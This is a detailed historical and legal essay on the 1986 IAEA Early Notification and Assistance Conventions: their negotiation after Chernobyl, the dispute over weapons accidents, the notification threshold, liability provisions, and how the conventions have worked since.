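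The IAEA's staff had prepared a working draft of each agreement. According to the Chilean expert, the final texts were longer and closer to what delegations wanted. But several proposals failed, including some that would have been useful in April. Argentina's expert regretted the loss of an article that would have required countries under a radioactive cloud to send measurements to the IAEA so that others could follow the cloud. Delegates dropped the article because of a legal argument about overlapping information from two sources. Swedish scientists had used such measurements to trace the cloud on 28 April, but the final text does not require anyone to share them.

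Iran's expert wanted the convention to encourage neighbouring states to plan together for emergencies. He removed the word "emergency" because some delegates disliked it, but the American expert still opposed the proposal, and Iran withdrew it. Turkey's delegate later called the lack of planning an "inherent deficiency" of the assistance agreement, according to the IAEA's *Record of the Seventh Plenary Meeting* (1987). Argentina's expert said that another clause had changed during the talks from a promise to use accident information only to protect health, and not for politics or commercial advantage, into a rule about confidentiality.

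### Nuclear weapons and military reactors

The delegations argued mostly about which accidents a state would have to report. Everyone agreed on including civilian power plants, but most delegations wanted a "full-scope" convention that would also cover accidents with nuclear weapons and fallout from weapons tests. Two countries refused. The IAEA minutes do not name both, but one was the United States. The other was probably Britain. Its expert said the eventual compromise was fully in line with the position she had frequently stated, whereas the French and Chinese experts said they had favoured full scope.

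The American expert argued that weapons accidents and tests were too small a hazard to public health to need detailed rules, and he also cited national security. India's expert replied that if the safeguards on weapons were as foolproof as the weapons' owners claimed, those owners would have virtually nothing to report. The expert added that a bare notice of an accident, to let neighbours protect their people, would not breach anyone's security.

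The proposals became weaker as the last day approached. On 11 August Argentina, France, Greece, India, Iran, Japan and Spain proposed a duty to report any nuclear accident or radiological emergency that could matter to another state. The text did not mention weapons but would have covered them. On 13 August Mexico suggested that, for accidents outside the list of covered facilities, states should only agree not to act against the convention's purposes. On 14 August Spain proposed leaving such accidents to the judgement of the state concerned, but the question was still open that evening.

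On the morning of 15 August several experts, including Iran's, asked van Gorkom to try once more. He consulted the nuclear-weapon states and returned with a one-sentence article, under which states "may notify" others of accidents that the duty to notify does not cover. Until the day before, the American expert had been instructed to oppose even an implicit reference to weapons activities, but Washington now authorised him to accept the sentence. Iran had earlier said it would block a consensus, and Spain had said it would not join the convention, but both gave way.

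In return they received spoken promises. The American, British, Soviet and Chinese experts said that their governments would report weapons accidents too. France's expert regretted the narrower scope, though he added that states implicitly kept the right to withhold information that might endanger their security. Japan's expert hoped that governments would treat the optional article as "a genuine legal obligation". But the whole dispute had been over the difference between an obligation and a promise, and the United States agreed to the article only because it was optional.

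Even with the compromise, the two reluctant governments accepted a broad duty. It applies to any nuclear reactor "wherever located", including those on military bases and in submarines. Australia's expert said that legal obligations covering both civil and military facilities would be unique in a treaty among many states, and that two of the nuclear-weapon states had at first been a long way from accepting them.

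### The threshold for notification

Under the final text, a state must report an accident that has caused, or may cause, a release across a border "that could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The wording is close to that of the 1985 guidelines and has the same weakness, because the government that had the accident judges whether a release could be significant. The delegates in the summer of 1986 knew how the Soviet government had used its judgement in April, and several delegations tried to replace the test.

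Italy first proposed a duty to report every significant release, whether or not it crossed a border. With Austria and Switzerland it then offered a narrower rule, under which a state had to notify others as soon as it took emergency measures to protect its own population. Foreigners can see an evacuation much more easily than an official's estimate of risk. Under this rule the Soviet Union would have had to notify other countries on 27 April, when the buses left Pripyat, whatever its leaders thought about the danger to Sweden. Under the adopted wording they could have argued a day later that the cloud had only reached Vilnius, still on Soviet territory, though the words "may result" would have made this a poor excuse.

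The Swiss expert argued that a warning required only once radioactivity had entered another state could hardly count as early. With earlier notice, neighbours could prepare their monitoring, and the country that had the accident could limit the rumours that damage its tourism and trade. He also pointed out that European governments had interpreted the same international radiation limits very differently after Chernobyl, so "significance" would mean different things in different countries.

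Opponents of the Italian, Austrian and Swiss proposal replied that it went beyond the Board's instructions. Italy's expert disagreed, saying that the Board had asked for rules on accidents with possible effects across borders and had not mentioned significance. He refused to join the consensus on this article and reserved Italy's position until September. The Dutch expert accepted the text on an "implicit understanding" that any accident requiring extensive protective measures outside the plant would count. That understanding is recorded in the minutes but not in the treaty, so a government that wanted to stay silent could dispute it. Canada, Portugal and Switzerland asked that the IAEA's governing bodies clarify the threshold, and van Gorkom's closing remarks listed it among questions that might need further study.

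The American expert was satisfied with the result because only the state that knew most about the accident had a duty to report it, which would avoid confusion in a crisis.

### Costs, immunities and liability

The assistance agreement caused fewer arguments. The 1984 guidelines had already suggested answers to its main problems. The draft favoured the countries that would send help. The state receiving help would give foreign personnel immunity from prosecution for what they did on duty, exempt them from taxes, take over lawsuits arising from their work and compensate them for their losses.

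Argentina's expert objected that the helpers would not be responsible for any damage they did, while a country in the middle of a disaster would pay for everything. He compared the text to a commercial service contract. Malaysia's expert had difficulties with the immunities, which his country's own laws would normally govern. The American expert said that Washington could offer help more easily if states accepted these articles in full. The delegates kept the articles but let each state declare itself not bound by them. They did the same with the clause that sends unresolved disputes to arbitration or the International Court of Justice. France's expert reserved the right to use all of these exemptions.

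The helpers may charge for their work or waive the cost. Luxembourg, which had no reactors but had one of the world's largest nuclear plants close to its border, thought it unfair that a state that caused an accident could charge a neighbour for help with the contamination. Its expert thought his government was very unlikely to sign. Indonesia's delegate later proposed an emergency fund run by the IAEA for countries that could not pay for a prompt response, and Sudan's wanted one for developing countries, according to the IAEA's *Record of the Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1987). The conventions set up no such fund, and the Belgian, Brazilian and American experts were either pleased or insistent that the agency would need no additional money.

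Neither convention deals with compensation for the accident itself, so a Swedish herder whose reindeer meat was unfit for sale could not use either one to claim against the Soviet Union. Austria and Luxembourg raised the matter in August. In September, according to the IAEA's *Provisional Record of the Fifth Plenary Meeting* (1987), delegates from Morocco, Saudi Arabia, Panama and Norway asked for rules on liability, and Ireland's delegate complained that the assistance convention had evaded the issue. Governments had left the most expensive question out of the negotiation, and nothing in the records suggests that the experts could have settled it in four weeks.

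### Adoption, signature and provisional application

The Board commended both texts to member states on 22 September, and the special session of the General Conference opened two days later in Vienna's Neue Hofburg palace. Many delegates repeated their regrets about weapons but did not reopen the texts. The conference dealt with other disputes separately. Syria, also speaking for 13 other delegations, contested the credentials of Israel's delegate, and a group of developing countries wanted the IAEA to prepare a ban on armed attacks against nuclear facilities.

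The conventions were one part of a broader political statement that diplomats had prepared the week before. The IAEA's *Draft of a Final Document* (1986) first recognises that nuclear power will remain an important source of energy, then reaffirms that each country is responsible for the safety of its own plants. It later adopts the two conventions and takes note of the promises to report other kinds of accident. Peru's delegate said that the paragraph on these promises and the conventions formed "an inseparable whole", which suggests that some governments relied on promises that the treaty itself did not contain.

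On 26 September, 153 days after the explosion, the conference adopted the conventions and opened them for signature. Adoption settles a treaty's text, but a state is bound only after it consents. In many countries, parliament has to ratify the treaty after a minister has signed it, which can take years. The drafters provided two ways to avoid this delay.

A state could consent by signature alone, if its own law permitted this, and each convention would enter into force thirty days after three states had consented. Norway's delegate announced that her country would be bound by both conventions on signing. Denmark's delegate said the same of the Notification Convention, but said that Denmark would have to ratify the Assistance Convention. A third state also consented to the Notification Convention by signature, and it entered into force on 27 October 1986, 184 days after the accident. The Assistance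 Convention entered into force on 26 February 1987.

Countries that had to wait for their parliaments could use provisional application, in which a government declares that it will follow a convention from signature or some later date, before the convention is in force for it. Greece's delegate said that his government would apply both conventions provisionally until its parliament ratified them. The IAEA also had to be ready, because both conventions give it tasks such as passing on notifications. In the IAEA's *Arrangements for Provisional Implementation of the Conventions Adopted at the Special Session* (1986), dated 2 October, Blix told member states that the agency could adapt its existing structure and that they should address all messages to him.

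The Philippine delegate called it unusual and seemingly unprecedented to draft and finalise two treaties in about a month, and said that governments had not had time to study them thoroughly. He also thought that three states out of the IAEA's 113 members were too few to represent the international community. Argentina's expert disliked the rule that a state would be bound if it signed without comment. When the Notification Convention took effect in late October, 184 days after the accident, it bound only the few states that had consented outright. Blix counted some 60 signatures by 11 November, according to the UN General Assembly's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Sixty-Fifth Meeting* (1986), but many of those governments, among them Indonesia, Ireland and Turkey, had signed or planned to sign subject to ratification.

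### Why it went so fast

The treaties took months, rather than the years expected in 1982, partly because earlier groups of experts had already done a good part of the work. The agency's staff had two months to produce working drafts and could take the structure, and often the wording, from the guidelines. The effect was clearest in the assistance agreement, which Australia's expert regarded as a "settled product" by the end of the August meeting. Delegates were still arguing on the last day about weapons, for which the earlier work had prepared no compromise. But the guidelines had been complete since January 1985, and nobody turned them into a treaty for 16 months. The American expert said in August that other countries had not been ready for a treaty until the last few months.

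The IAEA's existence also saved time. Governments did not have to decide where to negotiate, whom to invite or who would provide the drafts and interpreters. Both blocs already had ambassadors at the agency, and its Board met regularly and could set up the negotiation within four weeks. Gorbachev and the G7 leaders independently directed their proposals there. In his speech to the General Assembly, Blix credited governments with "making full use" of organisations they had already established. Yet the same Board had passed over the idea of a convention in 1979 and again in 1982. The forum and drafts can explain why the negotiation was short once governments wanted it, but not why they wanted it in May 1986.

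Public alarm, which delegates mentioned constantly, is the obvious candidate for what had changed. Explaining his new instructions on weapons, the American expert said that the world's public "urgently wished" to see the conventions approved. Ireland's delegate described how an accident 2,800 kilometres away had disturbed people at home, and Hungary's delegate complained of economic losses from what he considered unjustified restrictions on Hungarian exports. Such statements are partly rhetoric, but a government that changes its negotiating instructions overnight is probably responding to pressure.

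Public alarm had not been enough to produce a treaty before. The Three Mile Island accident frightened people in 1979 but led only to guidelines. In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, far more than had died from Chernobyl by the summer of 1986. Twenty-one months later, Belgium's delegate in Vienna could still only suggest the nuclear conventions as a model for the chemical industry. The harm in both earlier cases stayed almost entirely inside one country. Chernobyl's fallout reached voters and farmers in dozens of countries at once, and their governments could take up the lack of a warning with the Soviet government. Public fear did not determine what the treaties contained, however. Delegates said repeatedly that people at home would want weapons accidents included, but the duty to notify does not cover them.

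The Soviet Union also stood to gain from cooperating. Gorbachev had lost credibility through the delay, and a warning system let him appear as the author of the solution. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reports that Ronald Reagan left Tokyo convinced that the Soviet leader was almost desperate for a summit to repair his image. Reagan was a rival, but Soviet conduct fits his opinion. At the end of the August meeting, the Soviet expert presented the conventions as first steps towards the regime Gorbachev had suggested. In October, before the Notification Convention was in force, Moscow immediately told the IAEA about an accident on a Soviet nuclear submarine in the Atlantic, according to Blix. Moscow also used the occasion to promote its wider disarmament campaign. The IAEA's *Programme for Establishing an International Regime* (1986), a Soviet paper submitted during the special session, opens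 with Hiroshima and the danger of nuclear arsenals.

Soviet participation was essential, because a warning treaty without the country that had failed to warn would have been of little use to Sweden or Poland. But the Soviet Union did not start the process, since Kohl, the G7 and Australia had all raised the subject before Gorbachev's speech. Gorbachev's letter to Thatcher suggests that he had not settled on a convention ten days after the Board commissioned the drafts. Soviet resistance had been one obstacle in earlier years, but several Western governments had also insisted on national responsibility. The United States made the decisive concession on the hardest question of August 1986.

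Western governments with nuclear programmes also needed to repair public confidence in nuclear power. Italy's expert said that international measures were necessary to make nuclear energy more acceptable to the public, and that his government would find it difficult to continue developing it without public support. Indonesia's expert expected the conventions to restore confidence in nuclear energy. The deletions from the Tokyo statement and the first line of the final document also suggest this motive. It probably made it easier for ministries that had resisted international rules to accept some, since a rule about warnings did not affect the design or licensing of their reactors.

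But it can't account for the whole coalition. Austria, Ireland and Luxembourg had no nuclear power industry to protect, yet they pressed for stricter terms than most countries that had one. Denmark's delegate said the conventions would not be nearly sufficient to restore confidence, because they dealt only with what happens after an accident. Governments that wanted to reassure their citizens about nuclear power could also use other means, such as statements, safety reviews and visits by experts, which are all easier to arrange than a treaty.

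The conventions still placed fairly light obligations on governments. A government loses little by notifying others of an accident, at least once the radioactive material has left its territory and others can measure it. The Assistance Convention obliges a state to answer a request for help but leaves it free to refuse. The delegates made it optional to report accidents involving nuclear weapons, allowed exemptions from the clauses on immunities and lawsuits, and left compensation for later. Without these choices they would hardly have finished by 15 August, since on each of these points at least one government had said it could not accept more. India's expert thought the delegates had conceded too much, and described the drafts as "flawed by congenital defects".

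Sweden's expert was more generous. He said that states joining the Notification Convention would accept binding obligations that no treaty open to many countries had contained before, and that the meeting had achieved more than anyone could have expected. He was right that the legal step was new, but the modest content does not explain why governments took it in 1986. Four years earlier, experts had accepted much the same terms on assistance and had preferred to publish them as advice.

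## What the two conventions require

The Notification Convention has 17 articles, and the first eight contain nearly everything a government would need to look up in an emergency. The Centre for International Law, a university institute in Singapore, hosts the text online as *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986).

### Which accidents a state has to report

Article 1 lists the facilities and activities that can give rise to the duty. It covers nuclear reactors "wherever located", plants in the nuclear fuel cycle (such as those that make fuel or reprocess it after use), radioactive waste facilities, the transport and storage of fuel and waste, and radioactive materials used in farming, industry, medicine and research or to power spacecraft. A state has to report accidents at its own facilities and at those of any person or company under its jurisdiction or control.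 It may therefore have to report an accident on the other side of the world, as B. Moser's legal commentary in the volume by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA shows for ships, aircraft and satellites. If a ship or aircraft has an accident while carrying nuclear fuel, the duty falls on the state that registered it or, if a state owns it, on that state. For a satellite, it falls on the state that launched it.

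The accident must also pass a two-part test. It must have released radioactive material or be likely to, and the material must have crossed an international border, or be able to cross one, in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". A merely possible release does not trigger the duty, but once a release is likely, the possibility that it will cross a border is enough. If the fuel of a reactor near a border is melting and the containment building is about to fail, the government has to warn its neighbours before anything has escaped. According to the IAEA's minutes, the Swiss expert at the August meeting described the threshold as the actual release of radioactivity into the affected state, but the adopted wording is broader.

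The convention does not define "accident" any further. Moser takes it to mean something that happens suddenly or within a very short time, whether or not it was foreseeable. Small daily leaks from a plant over a period of years would probably not count. Argentina's expert complained in August that Article 1 didn't match the Assistance Convention or the IAEA's own safety publications on what a nuclear accident is.

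### What the warning contains and who receives it

Article 2 requires the state to notify the IAEA and the countries that are or may be physically affected "forthwith", meaning immediately. This first message need only report the accident, its nature, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location. The state must then "promptly" send whatever information it has that would help those countries limit the harm. It owes both messages to every country at risk, including those that have not joined the convention. It can send them directly or through the IAEA, and Moser advises doing both when time is short.

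Article 5 lists eight kinds of data for the second message, but a state must send them only "as then available". It must add to them at "appropriate intervals" until the emergency ends. A government that does not yet know how much material has escaped can leave that figure out, but it must still send the data it has.

Under Article 6, an affected country can ask the accident state for further information or consultations, and the accident state must respond promptly "as far as is reasonably practicable". Moser notes that this duty applies only to requests from affected countries that are parties to the convention.

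Article 7 also requires each party to name its competent authorities and a point of contact that is available around the clock, and the IAEA keeps the list. This addresses what went wrong on 28 April 1986, when a Swedish diplomat telephoned three Soviet offices and learned nothing. Under Article 7, one office would have been responsible for issuing and receiving messages about the accident.

The IAEA's task is to pass on information. When it receives a notification, it must immediately inform all parties to the convention, all its member states, other countries at risk and the relevant international organisations. It then supplies the details on request, but only to parties, member states and international organisations. Argentina's expert pointed out that an affected country in none of these groups would have to rely on the country where the accident happened to send them. The convention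 gives the IAEA no power to demand information or inspect the plant, and the agency has no duty to inform others until it receives a notification.

Under Article 8, a country that has no nuclear activities of its own but borders a nuclear state that has not joined the convention can ask the IAEA to study the feasibility of a radiation monitoring system. Argentina's expert pointed out that the text does not settle what the country should do with the measurements or whom it should send them to.

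### Chernobyl's first sixty hours under the convention

If the Notification Convention had been in force in April 1986 and the Soviet Union had been a party, then on the wording alone the duty to notify would have begun when Reactor 4 exploded, at about 1:24 a.m. Moscow time on Saturday 26 April. The explosion threw part of the fuel into the open air, so the accident immediately met the first part of the test. The text also requires that a release "may" cross a border. The nearest country outside the Soviet Union was more than 400 kilometres away, but a burning, open reactor can send material that far.

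But nobody can report an accident before learning of it, and the convention does not specify whose knowledge counts. On Saturday the plant's director and the power ministry were telling the party leadership that the fire was out and the reactor intact. An official who believed them could honestly have concluded that no significant release was likely. But on the same day the KGB sent Moscow its radiation readings from Pripyat, and Shcherbina's commission saw the site for itself. After that, the government had no good reason to doubt that the release was serious, so the duty to notify arose on Saturday, within the first 24 hours.

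A Soviet lawyer might have argued on Saturday that serious contamination 400 kilometres away was still speculative, but that argument became untenable on Sunday, when the reactor was still open, the cloud had reached Vilnius and the government was evacuating Pripyat.

The border with Belarus, about 20 kilometres from the plant, complicates the case. Ukraine and Belarus were Soviet republics, but they had their own seats in the IAEA, and the Los Angeles Times reported at the time that their officials signed the 1986 agreements separately. Formally, one member state was contaminating another, probably within hours, and the text would have entitled the Belarusian authorities to the information that their party leader later complained of not receiving. Officials in Moscow would hardly have regarded this as an international border. It is one now, so the same accident today would meet the second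 part of the test almost immediately.

By midday on Monday, about sixty hours after the explosion, Soviet officials could have supplied most of the data in Article 5:

| Data required | What Soviet officials could have reported |
|---|---|
| Time, place and nature of the accident | About 1:24 a.m. on 26 April at Chernobyl; explosion and fire |
| Facility | Reactor 4, an RBMK |
| Cause and expected development | A test during a planned shutdown; the reactor was open and still releasing material. The full technical cause was unknown |
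| Characteristics of the release | Material at high altitude; no reliable figure for the amount |
| Weather | Wind measurements and forecasts from the state weather service |
| Monitoring results | 14 to 50 thousandths of a roentgen an hour in Pripyat on Saturday; the cloud over Vilnius on Sunday; 1,000 roentgens near the reactor by Monday |
| Protective measures outside the plant | Evacuation of Pripyat from 2 p.m. on Sunday |
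| Predicted behaviour of the release over time | A rough estimate at best, since the release went on for days |

The first message would have been much easier, because the ministry already had the necessary information on Saturday. A short notice to the IAEA that day would have obliged the agency to alert all its members, including Sweden, more than a day before the alarm at Forsmark. The statement on Soviet television on Monday evening would have been inadequate even as a late notification, because it omitted the date of the accident.

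An early message might also have been wrong. If the government had forwarded the power ministry's Saturday report, the Swedes would have received a false all-clear. The convention sets no penalty for a false notification. It only obliges the state to keep sending information as the emergency develops, which here would have meant correcting the first message within a day.

The accident at Three Mile Island would not have created a duty to notify. Reactors are on the list, and part of the core melted, but the containment building held and no significant radiation escaped. The nearest foreign country, Canada, was more than 300 kilometres away, and nothing that could affect Canadians' health had crossed the border or was going to. American officials were less sure of this in the first days, and a cautious government would have given notice anyway, but the text does not require notice when a reactor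 is badly damaged and its containment holds.

The rule that Italy, Austria and Switzerland proposed in August 1986 would have given a different result for Three Mile Island, because it depended on emergency measures taken within the country. Two days into that accident, the governor of Pennsylvania advised pregnant women and small children near the plant to leave.

### Where the duty to warn is weak

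The state that has the accident judges whether a release "could be" significant, and Italy's expert objected to this in August. For the first hours or days, nobody else has the facts to contradict that state. When Italy ratified the convention in 1990, it stated that governments should report every accident, even one whose effects stay inside the country. Saudi Arabia had said much the same three months earlier. These statements are opinions and do not bind other governments.

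Apart from the question of who judges whether an accident is significant, the word "significance" is itself vague. The Swiss expert wanted the IAEA and the World Health Organization to set a uniform definition. Sweden's expert expected neighbouring countries to agree on well-defined trigger levels in bilateral or regional treaties, which Article 9 of the convention encourages. At the September session, the Netherlands called on states to report voluntarily all accidents that lead to an emergency response outside the plant, according to the Los Angeles Times. This test would have left much less to judgement, because anyone can see whether such a response has begun. But a draft resolution published by the IAEA shows that the conference only considered asking the Board to continue discussing this proposal and several others.

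The convention also sets no limit in hours. It requires notice "forthwith", which is in one way stricter than a limit, since officials given 24 hours might wait for 23. But another country would find it hard to show that a government was late. It would have to establish when the accident met the test and when the government knew, and most of the evidence would be in the government's own files. The Chernobyl minutes became available only years later, some of them after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

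Governments can also restrict how others use the information. Under Article 5, recipients may use it without restriction "except when such information is provided in confidence". This exception covers the detailed data but not the first message, so a state cannot use it to keep the existence, nature, time or place of the accident confidential. But a health ministry that banned milk on the basis of confidential measurements could be unable to show farmers why. In August, France's expert went further and claimed an implicit right to withhold information that would endanger national security. The text contains no such exception. If governments accepted his reading, the duty would be much less useful for military reactors, because a state could always cite security as a reason to withhold information about them.

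The convention has no sanctions for a state that stays silent. Under Article 11, states that disagree about its interpretation or application must first try to settle the dispute by negotiation or other peaceful means. If they fail to do so within a year, either can take it to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice. A ruling would come far too late to guide decisions about milk or iodine tablets, though it might deter another government from staying silent.

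Article 11 lets a state declare that it does not accept this procedure, and then no other party can use it against that state. Of the roughly 130 states that have joined, 37 have opted out, Iraq only in part, according to the declarations listed in the Treaty Database's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, which the Dutch government maintains. They include the United States, Russia, China and France, but not Britain, the fifth recognised nuclear-weapon state. The Soviet Union declared when it ratified in December 1986 that a dispute could go to a court or arbitrator only if all sides agreed in each case. If it had made the same declaration before the accident, Sweden could not have brought a case without Soviet consent.

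Two of the declarations concern relations with Israel. Iraq stated that its ratification did not imply recognition of Israel. Saudi Arabia said that its accession "shall not lead to any involvement with Israel" on matters under the conventions. Israel objected to both and announced that it would treat each country with "complete reciprocity". Read literally, these statements could mean that neither side would warn the other of an accident. This matters less in practice because a state can notify the IAEA alone, and the agency must then inform everyone.

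### Accidents with nuclear weapons

Legal commentators disagree, even within one book, about whether the nuclear-weapon states have to report accidents with their weapons. Moser calls this part of the convention "purely optional". In the book's opening chapter, three lawyers from the IAEA's legal office (Rautenbach, Tonhauser and Wetherall) write in a footnote that the five states accepted "the obligation to notify and to provide detailed information on all accidents", and that this implicitly includes military nuclear facilities.

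The lawyers are right about military facilities, and Moser agrees with them. Article 1 applies to any reactor and any fuel cycle plant, whether a power company or a navy runs it, but it does not list weapons. If a bomber crashed near a border and scattered plutonium from its bombs, or if fallout from a weapons test drifted over a neighbour, the only relevant provision would be Article 3, the late compromise under which states "may notify" others. Article 3 creates no duty and doesn't mention the detailed data.

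The lawyers' footnote would still be correct if the five governments had bound themselves by their public promises. A state can do this. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France's public statements about ending its atmospheric nuclear tests were legally binding because France had intended them to be. So the question is whether the five governments intended their 1986 promises to be binding.

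Delegates from three nuclear-weapon states spoke on the opening day of the special session, according to the IAEA's *Record of the First Plenary Meeting* (1987). The American delegate said that the United States would "voluntarily" provide notification of any other nuclear accident with possible effects across borders. The British minister said that his government "intended" to inform the IAEA and the states at risk of any accident at its military installations. Shcherbina, the head of the Soviet delegation, said that the Soviet Union was prepared to report all nuclear accidents that might send radioactivity across a border. China's expert had told the August meeting that his government was prepared to report accidents caused by nuclear weapons "in accordance with" the new Article 3, which made notification optional.

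The American promise is the clearest evidence against a legal duty, because an undertaking to do something "voluntarily" is hard to read as a binding obligation, especially from a government that had spent the summer refusing one. The Soviet statement comes closest to an unconditional commitment, but being "prepared" to do something is weaker than undertaking to do it. Britain put its promise in writing when it ratified in 1990, saying it "would in practice notify", which describes a policy. The other four nuclear-weapon states made no written declaration on the subject when they joined.

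Other governments also mostly understood the promises as voluntary. Belgium's delegate asked the nuclear-weapon states in September to announce "their intention voluntarily to notify" such accidents, according to the IAEA's record of the fifth meeting. Egypt and Sri Lanka declared when they joined that they read the convention in the light of the promises, which they said all five governments, including France, had made "on a voluntary basis". The IAEA (1986) draft of the session's final document describes the promises only as declarations of "readiness".

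India is the exception. It joined in 1988 because of what it called the "solemn assurances" of the five, and said that its own policy was to give public declarations the same validity as other international commitments. But in the same declaration, India called the convention defective because it does not require nuclear-weapon states to report accidents involving weapons. India would not have needed to complain if the assurances had the same force as law. Moser's reading is therefore the better one for weapons. The five governments have a legal duty to report accidents at their military reactors and fuel plants, but have made only a political promise to report accidents with the weapons themselves.

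### Asking for help

The Assistance Convention has 19 articles, and the text is in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). A state receives help under the convention only if it asks. Any party may request help from any other party, the IAEA or another international organisation, even if the accident started outside the requesting party's territory.

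The requesting state describes the help it needs, or works this out with the helper if it cannot yet tell. A state that receives a request must "promptly decide" whether it can help and on what terms, and communicate its decision, but it does not have to explain a refusal. Under the convention, parties are also asked to tell the IAEA in advance which experts, equipment and materials they could make available, though only "within the limits of their capabilities". Requests can include medical treatment abroad or the temporary relocation of people to another country.

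The IAEA passes requests on to states that may have what the requesting state needs, offers any resources it has set aside, and coordinates the international help if the requesting state wants this. It also helps countries prepare emergency plans and train staff before an accident. Egypt's expert doubted how binding some of these duties were. In Article 5, the states only "request" these services, and he pointed out that the IAEA could not be bound to provide them until its governing bodies had decided to.

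As in the 1984 guidelines, the requesting state has overall control and the sending state supervises its own team. Either side can ask to end the help at any time after consultation. Countries on the route must "seek to facilitate" the passage of people and equipment. The helpers must keep confidential information secret and make every effort to coordinate with the requesting state before releasing information about the assistance. The 1963 Nordic agreement had a stricter secrecy clause.

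### Who pays and who answers for mistakes

Moser describes free help as the basic principle, but Article 7 only says that a state "may offer" it. When deciding, the sending state must consider where the accident originated and the needs of developing countries and countries without nuclear facilities. This partly answers Luxembourg's complaint about charges, but a country contaminated by a neighbour can only argue for free help, because it has no right to it.

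Suppose a foreign engineer advises a plant's operator to release gas from the reactor building, the wind turns, and the gas contaminates a farm. The farmer sues. If the requesting state has accepted the convention in full, the engineer is immune from its courts for anything done on duty, and the state must handle the farmer's claim and pay it if it succeeds. The state may not sue the engineer or the engineer's government. If the engineer dies during the work, the state also owes compensation for the death. The one general exception is "willful misconduct". A helper who was only reckless keeps the protection, though the Nordic agreement would have withdrawn it.

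The convention also bars the requesting state from taxing helpers on their work, charging duty on their equipment or seizing it. The state must help to clean contaminated equipment before sending it home. It does not have to extend these privileges to its own citizens or permanent residents who work for the foreign team. Helpers must obey local laws and stay out of domestic politics.

When they join the Assistance Convention, states can reject all or part of the immunities and tax exemptions in Article 8. They can also reject all or part of the rules on claims in Article 10, or refuse to apply those rules where a helper was grossly negligent. They can opt out of the dispute procedure, which is the same as in the Notification Convention. Neither convention has a general article on reservations. Egypt's expert observed that states could therefore add other reservations, as long as these were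 compatible with the convention's purpose, and he expected arguments about what that purpose was.

The scope of the Assistance Convention is also uncertain. It applies to a "nuclear accident or radiological emergency", but neither defines these terms nor limits them to a list of facilities. Egypt's expert took this to mean that it covered more than the Notification Convention. Moser wondered whether a country harmed by nuclear weapons in a war between other countries could use it to ask for help. He thought the wording would allow this, but the IAEA's work is confined to peaceful uses of nuclear energy, so he recommended a clarifying amendment.

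For a government about to send a team, the opt-outs are more pressing. Before the team leaves, the government has to check which declarations the other state has made, because these determine whether a local court could try its engineers and who would pay if their advice proved wrong.

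## How the conventions have worked since 1987

In 1998 two IAEA officials, Flakus and Johnson, wrote in the IAEA Bulletin that the Notification Convention had "never needed to be formally invoked" in its first decade. Governments had, however, been using the Assistance Convention since the year it took effect. Since 1998 countries have asked for help many times and regularly sent the IAEA messages about mishaps, but it is still hard to find an accident that a government plainly reported because the Notification Convention obliged it to.

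The phrase "formally invoked" is a little misleading, because the Notification Convention has no procedure for invoking it. A state complies by sending a message, whether or not the message cites the treaty. Few accidents since 1986 have come near the convention's threshold. Governments' responses to incidents are therefore better evidence of how the convention has worked than the absence of a formal act.

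### Members, and four supposed withdrawals

The Notification Convention had 76 parties at the end of 1996, according to an IAEA circular, and 133 in November 2023, according to a later IAEA list. Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan joined in 2025. The NEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* now lists 136 parties, of which 132 are states and four are international organisations, such as the World Health Organization. The states include all 31 countries that the NEA marks as running at least one nuclear power plant. The Assistance Convention had 72 parties at the end of 1996 and 128 in November 2023, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*.

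North Korea is the most obvious gap. It signed both conventions in September 1986 and said it would apply them provisionally "in view of the urgency of the question of nuclear safety", but the Treaty Database shows no ratification of the Notification Convention in the forty years since.

Bulgaria, Hungary, Mongolia and Poland have withdrawn reservations to the conventions, so they now accept more of them than they did when they joined. As Soviet allies, they had all refused to let a court or arbitrator settle disputes without every side's consent. Bulgaria withdrew its reservation on 11 May 1994, according to an IAEA list, and the other three withdrew theirs too. The four countries are sometimes said to have denounced the Assistance Convention, but the IAEA's records do not support this. The 1996 circular lists all four as parties to both conventions, and the Treaty Database, which has a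 column for renunciations, shows none by these countries for the Notification Convention. The mistake probably comes from the IAEA's status lists, which put declarations and withdrawals in a single column, so a reader could easily take the withdrawal of a reservation for a country's exit.

Many states attached conditions when they joined the Assistance Convention. By the end of 1996 about a dozen parties, including France, India, South Korea and Spain, had rejected the immunities and tax exemptions for foreign helpers. Sweden reserved the right to reclaim money from a helper who caused damage on purpose or through gross negligence. Saudi Arabia would not commit to letting rescue teams cross its territory unless it had diplomatic relations with the states concerned. The United States declared that it would expect repayment unless it said otherwise, and that it would offer other countries only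 as much immunity as they offered in return. So far these differences have been less of an obstacle in emergencies than a lawyer could reasonably have expected, because the IAEA has often helped countries that had not joined the convention.

### The emergency centre in Vienna

The conventions gave the IAEA the job of passing on messages, so the agency set up an Emergency Response Centre, which began operating in 1989. The agency tested the centre in exercises with up to 50 staff and used the World Meteorological Organization's telecommunication network to send weather and radiation data to many countries at once. By 1996 the agency listed 245 national contact points.

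In 2005 the agency replaced it with a larger Incident and Emergency Centre. According to the Counter-IED Report's *From Preparedness to Resilience*, which reprints an IAEA article, the centre has 29 permanent experts and more than 200 other staff on standby. It is open at all hours but moves to full operation only when it receives a report that meets set criteria, such as the declaration of an emergency at a nuclear power plant.

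National authorities send these reports through a protected website called the Unified System for Information Exchange in Incidents and Emergencies (USIE). Officials on the IAEA's list of contact points can post messages there, and their counterparts in other countries can read them and ask questions. According to a copy of the same article at Energy Jobline, an earthquake of magnitude 7.6 struck Japan's Ishikawa prefecture at 07:10 UTC on 1 January 2024, and just over an hour later the centre received a message through USIE that it might have affected six Japanese nuclear power plants. The authorities reported no abnormalities. Japan had no duty under the Notification Convention to send this message, since there was no release and no prospect of one crossing a border.

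States also report events that are far too small to matter abroad. The IAEA publishes some of them with a rating from 0 to 7, where Chernobyl is a 7. In July 2026, for example, a trainee radiographer in the United States exceeded the annual dose limit after failing to check that a radioactive source had gone back into its container, an event rated 2. These reports keep the communication channels in use, and the officials who exchange them already know each other when something serious happens.

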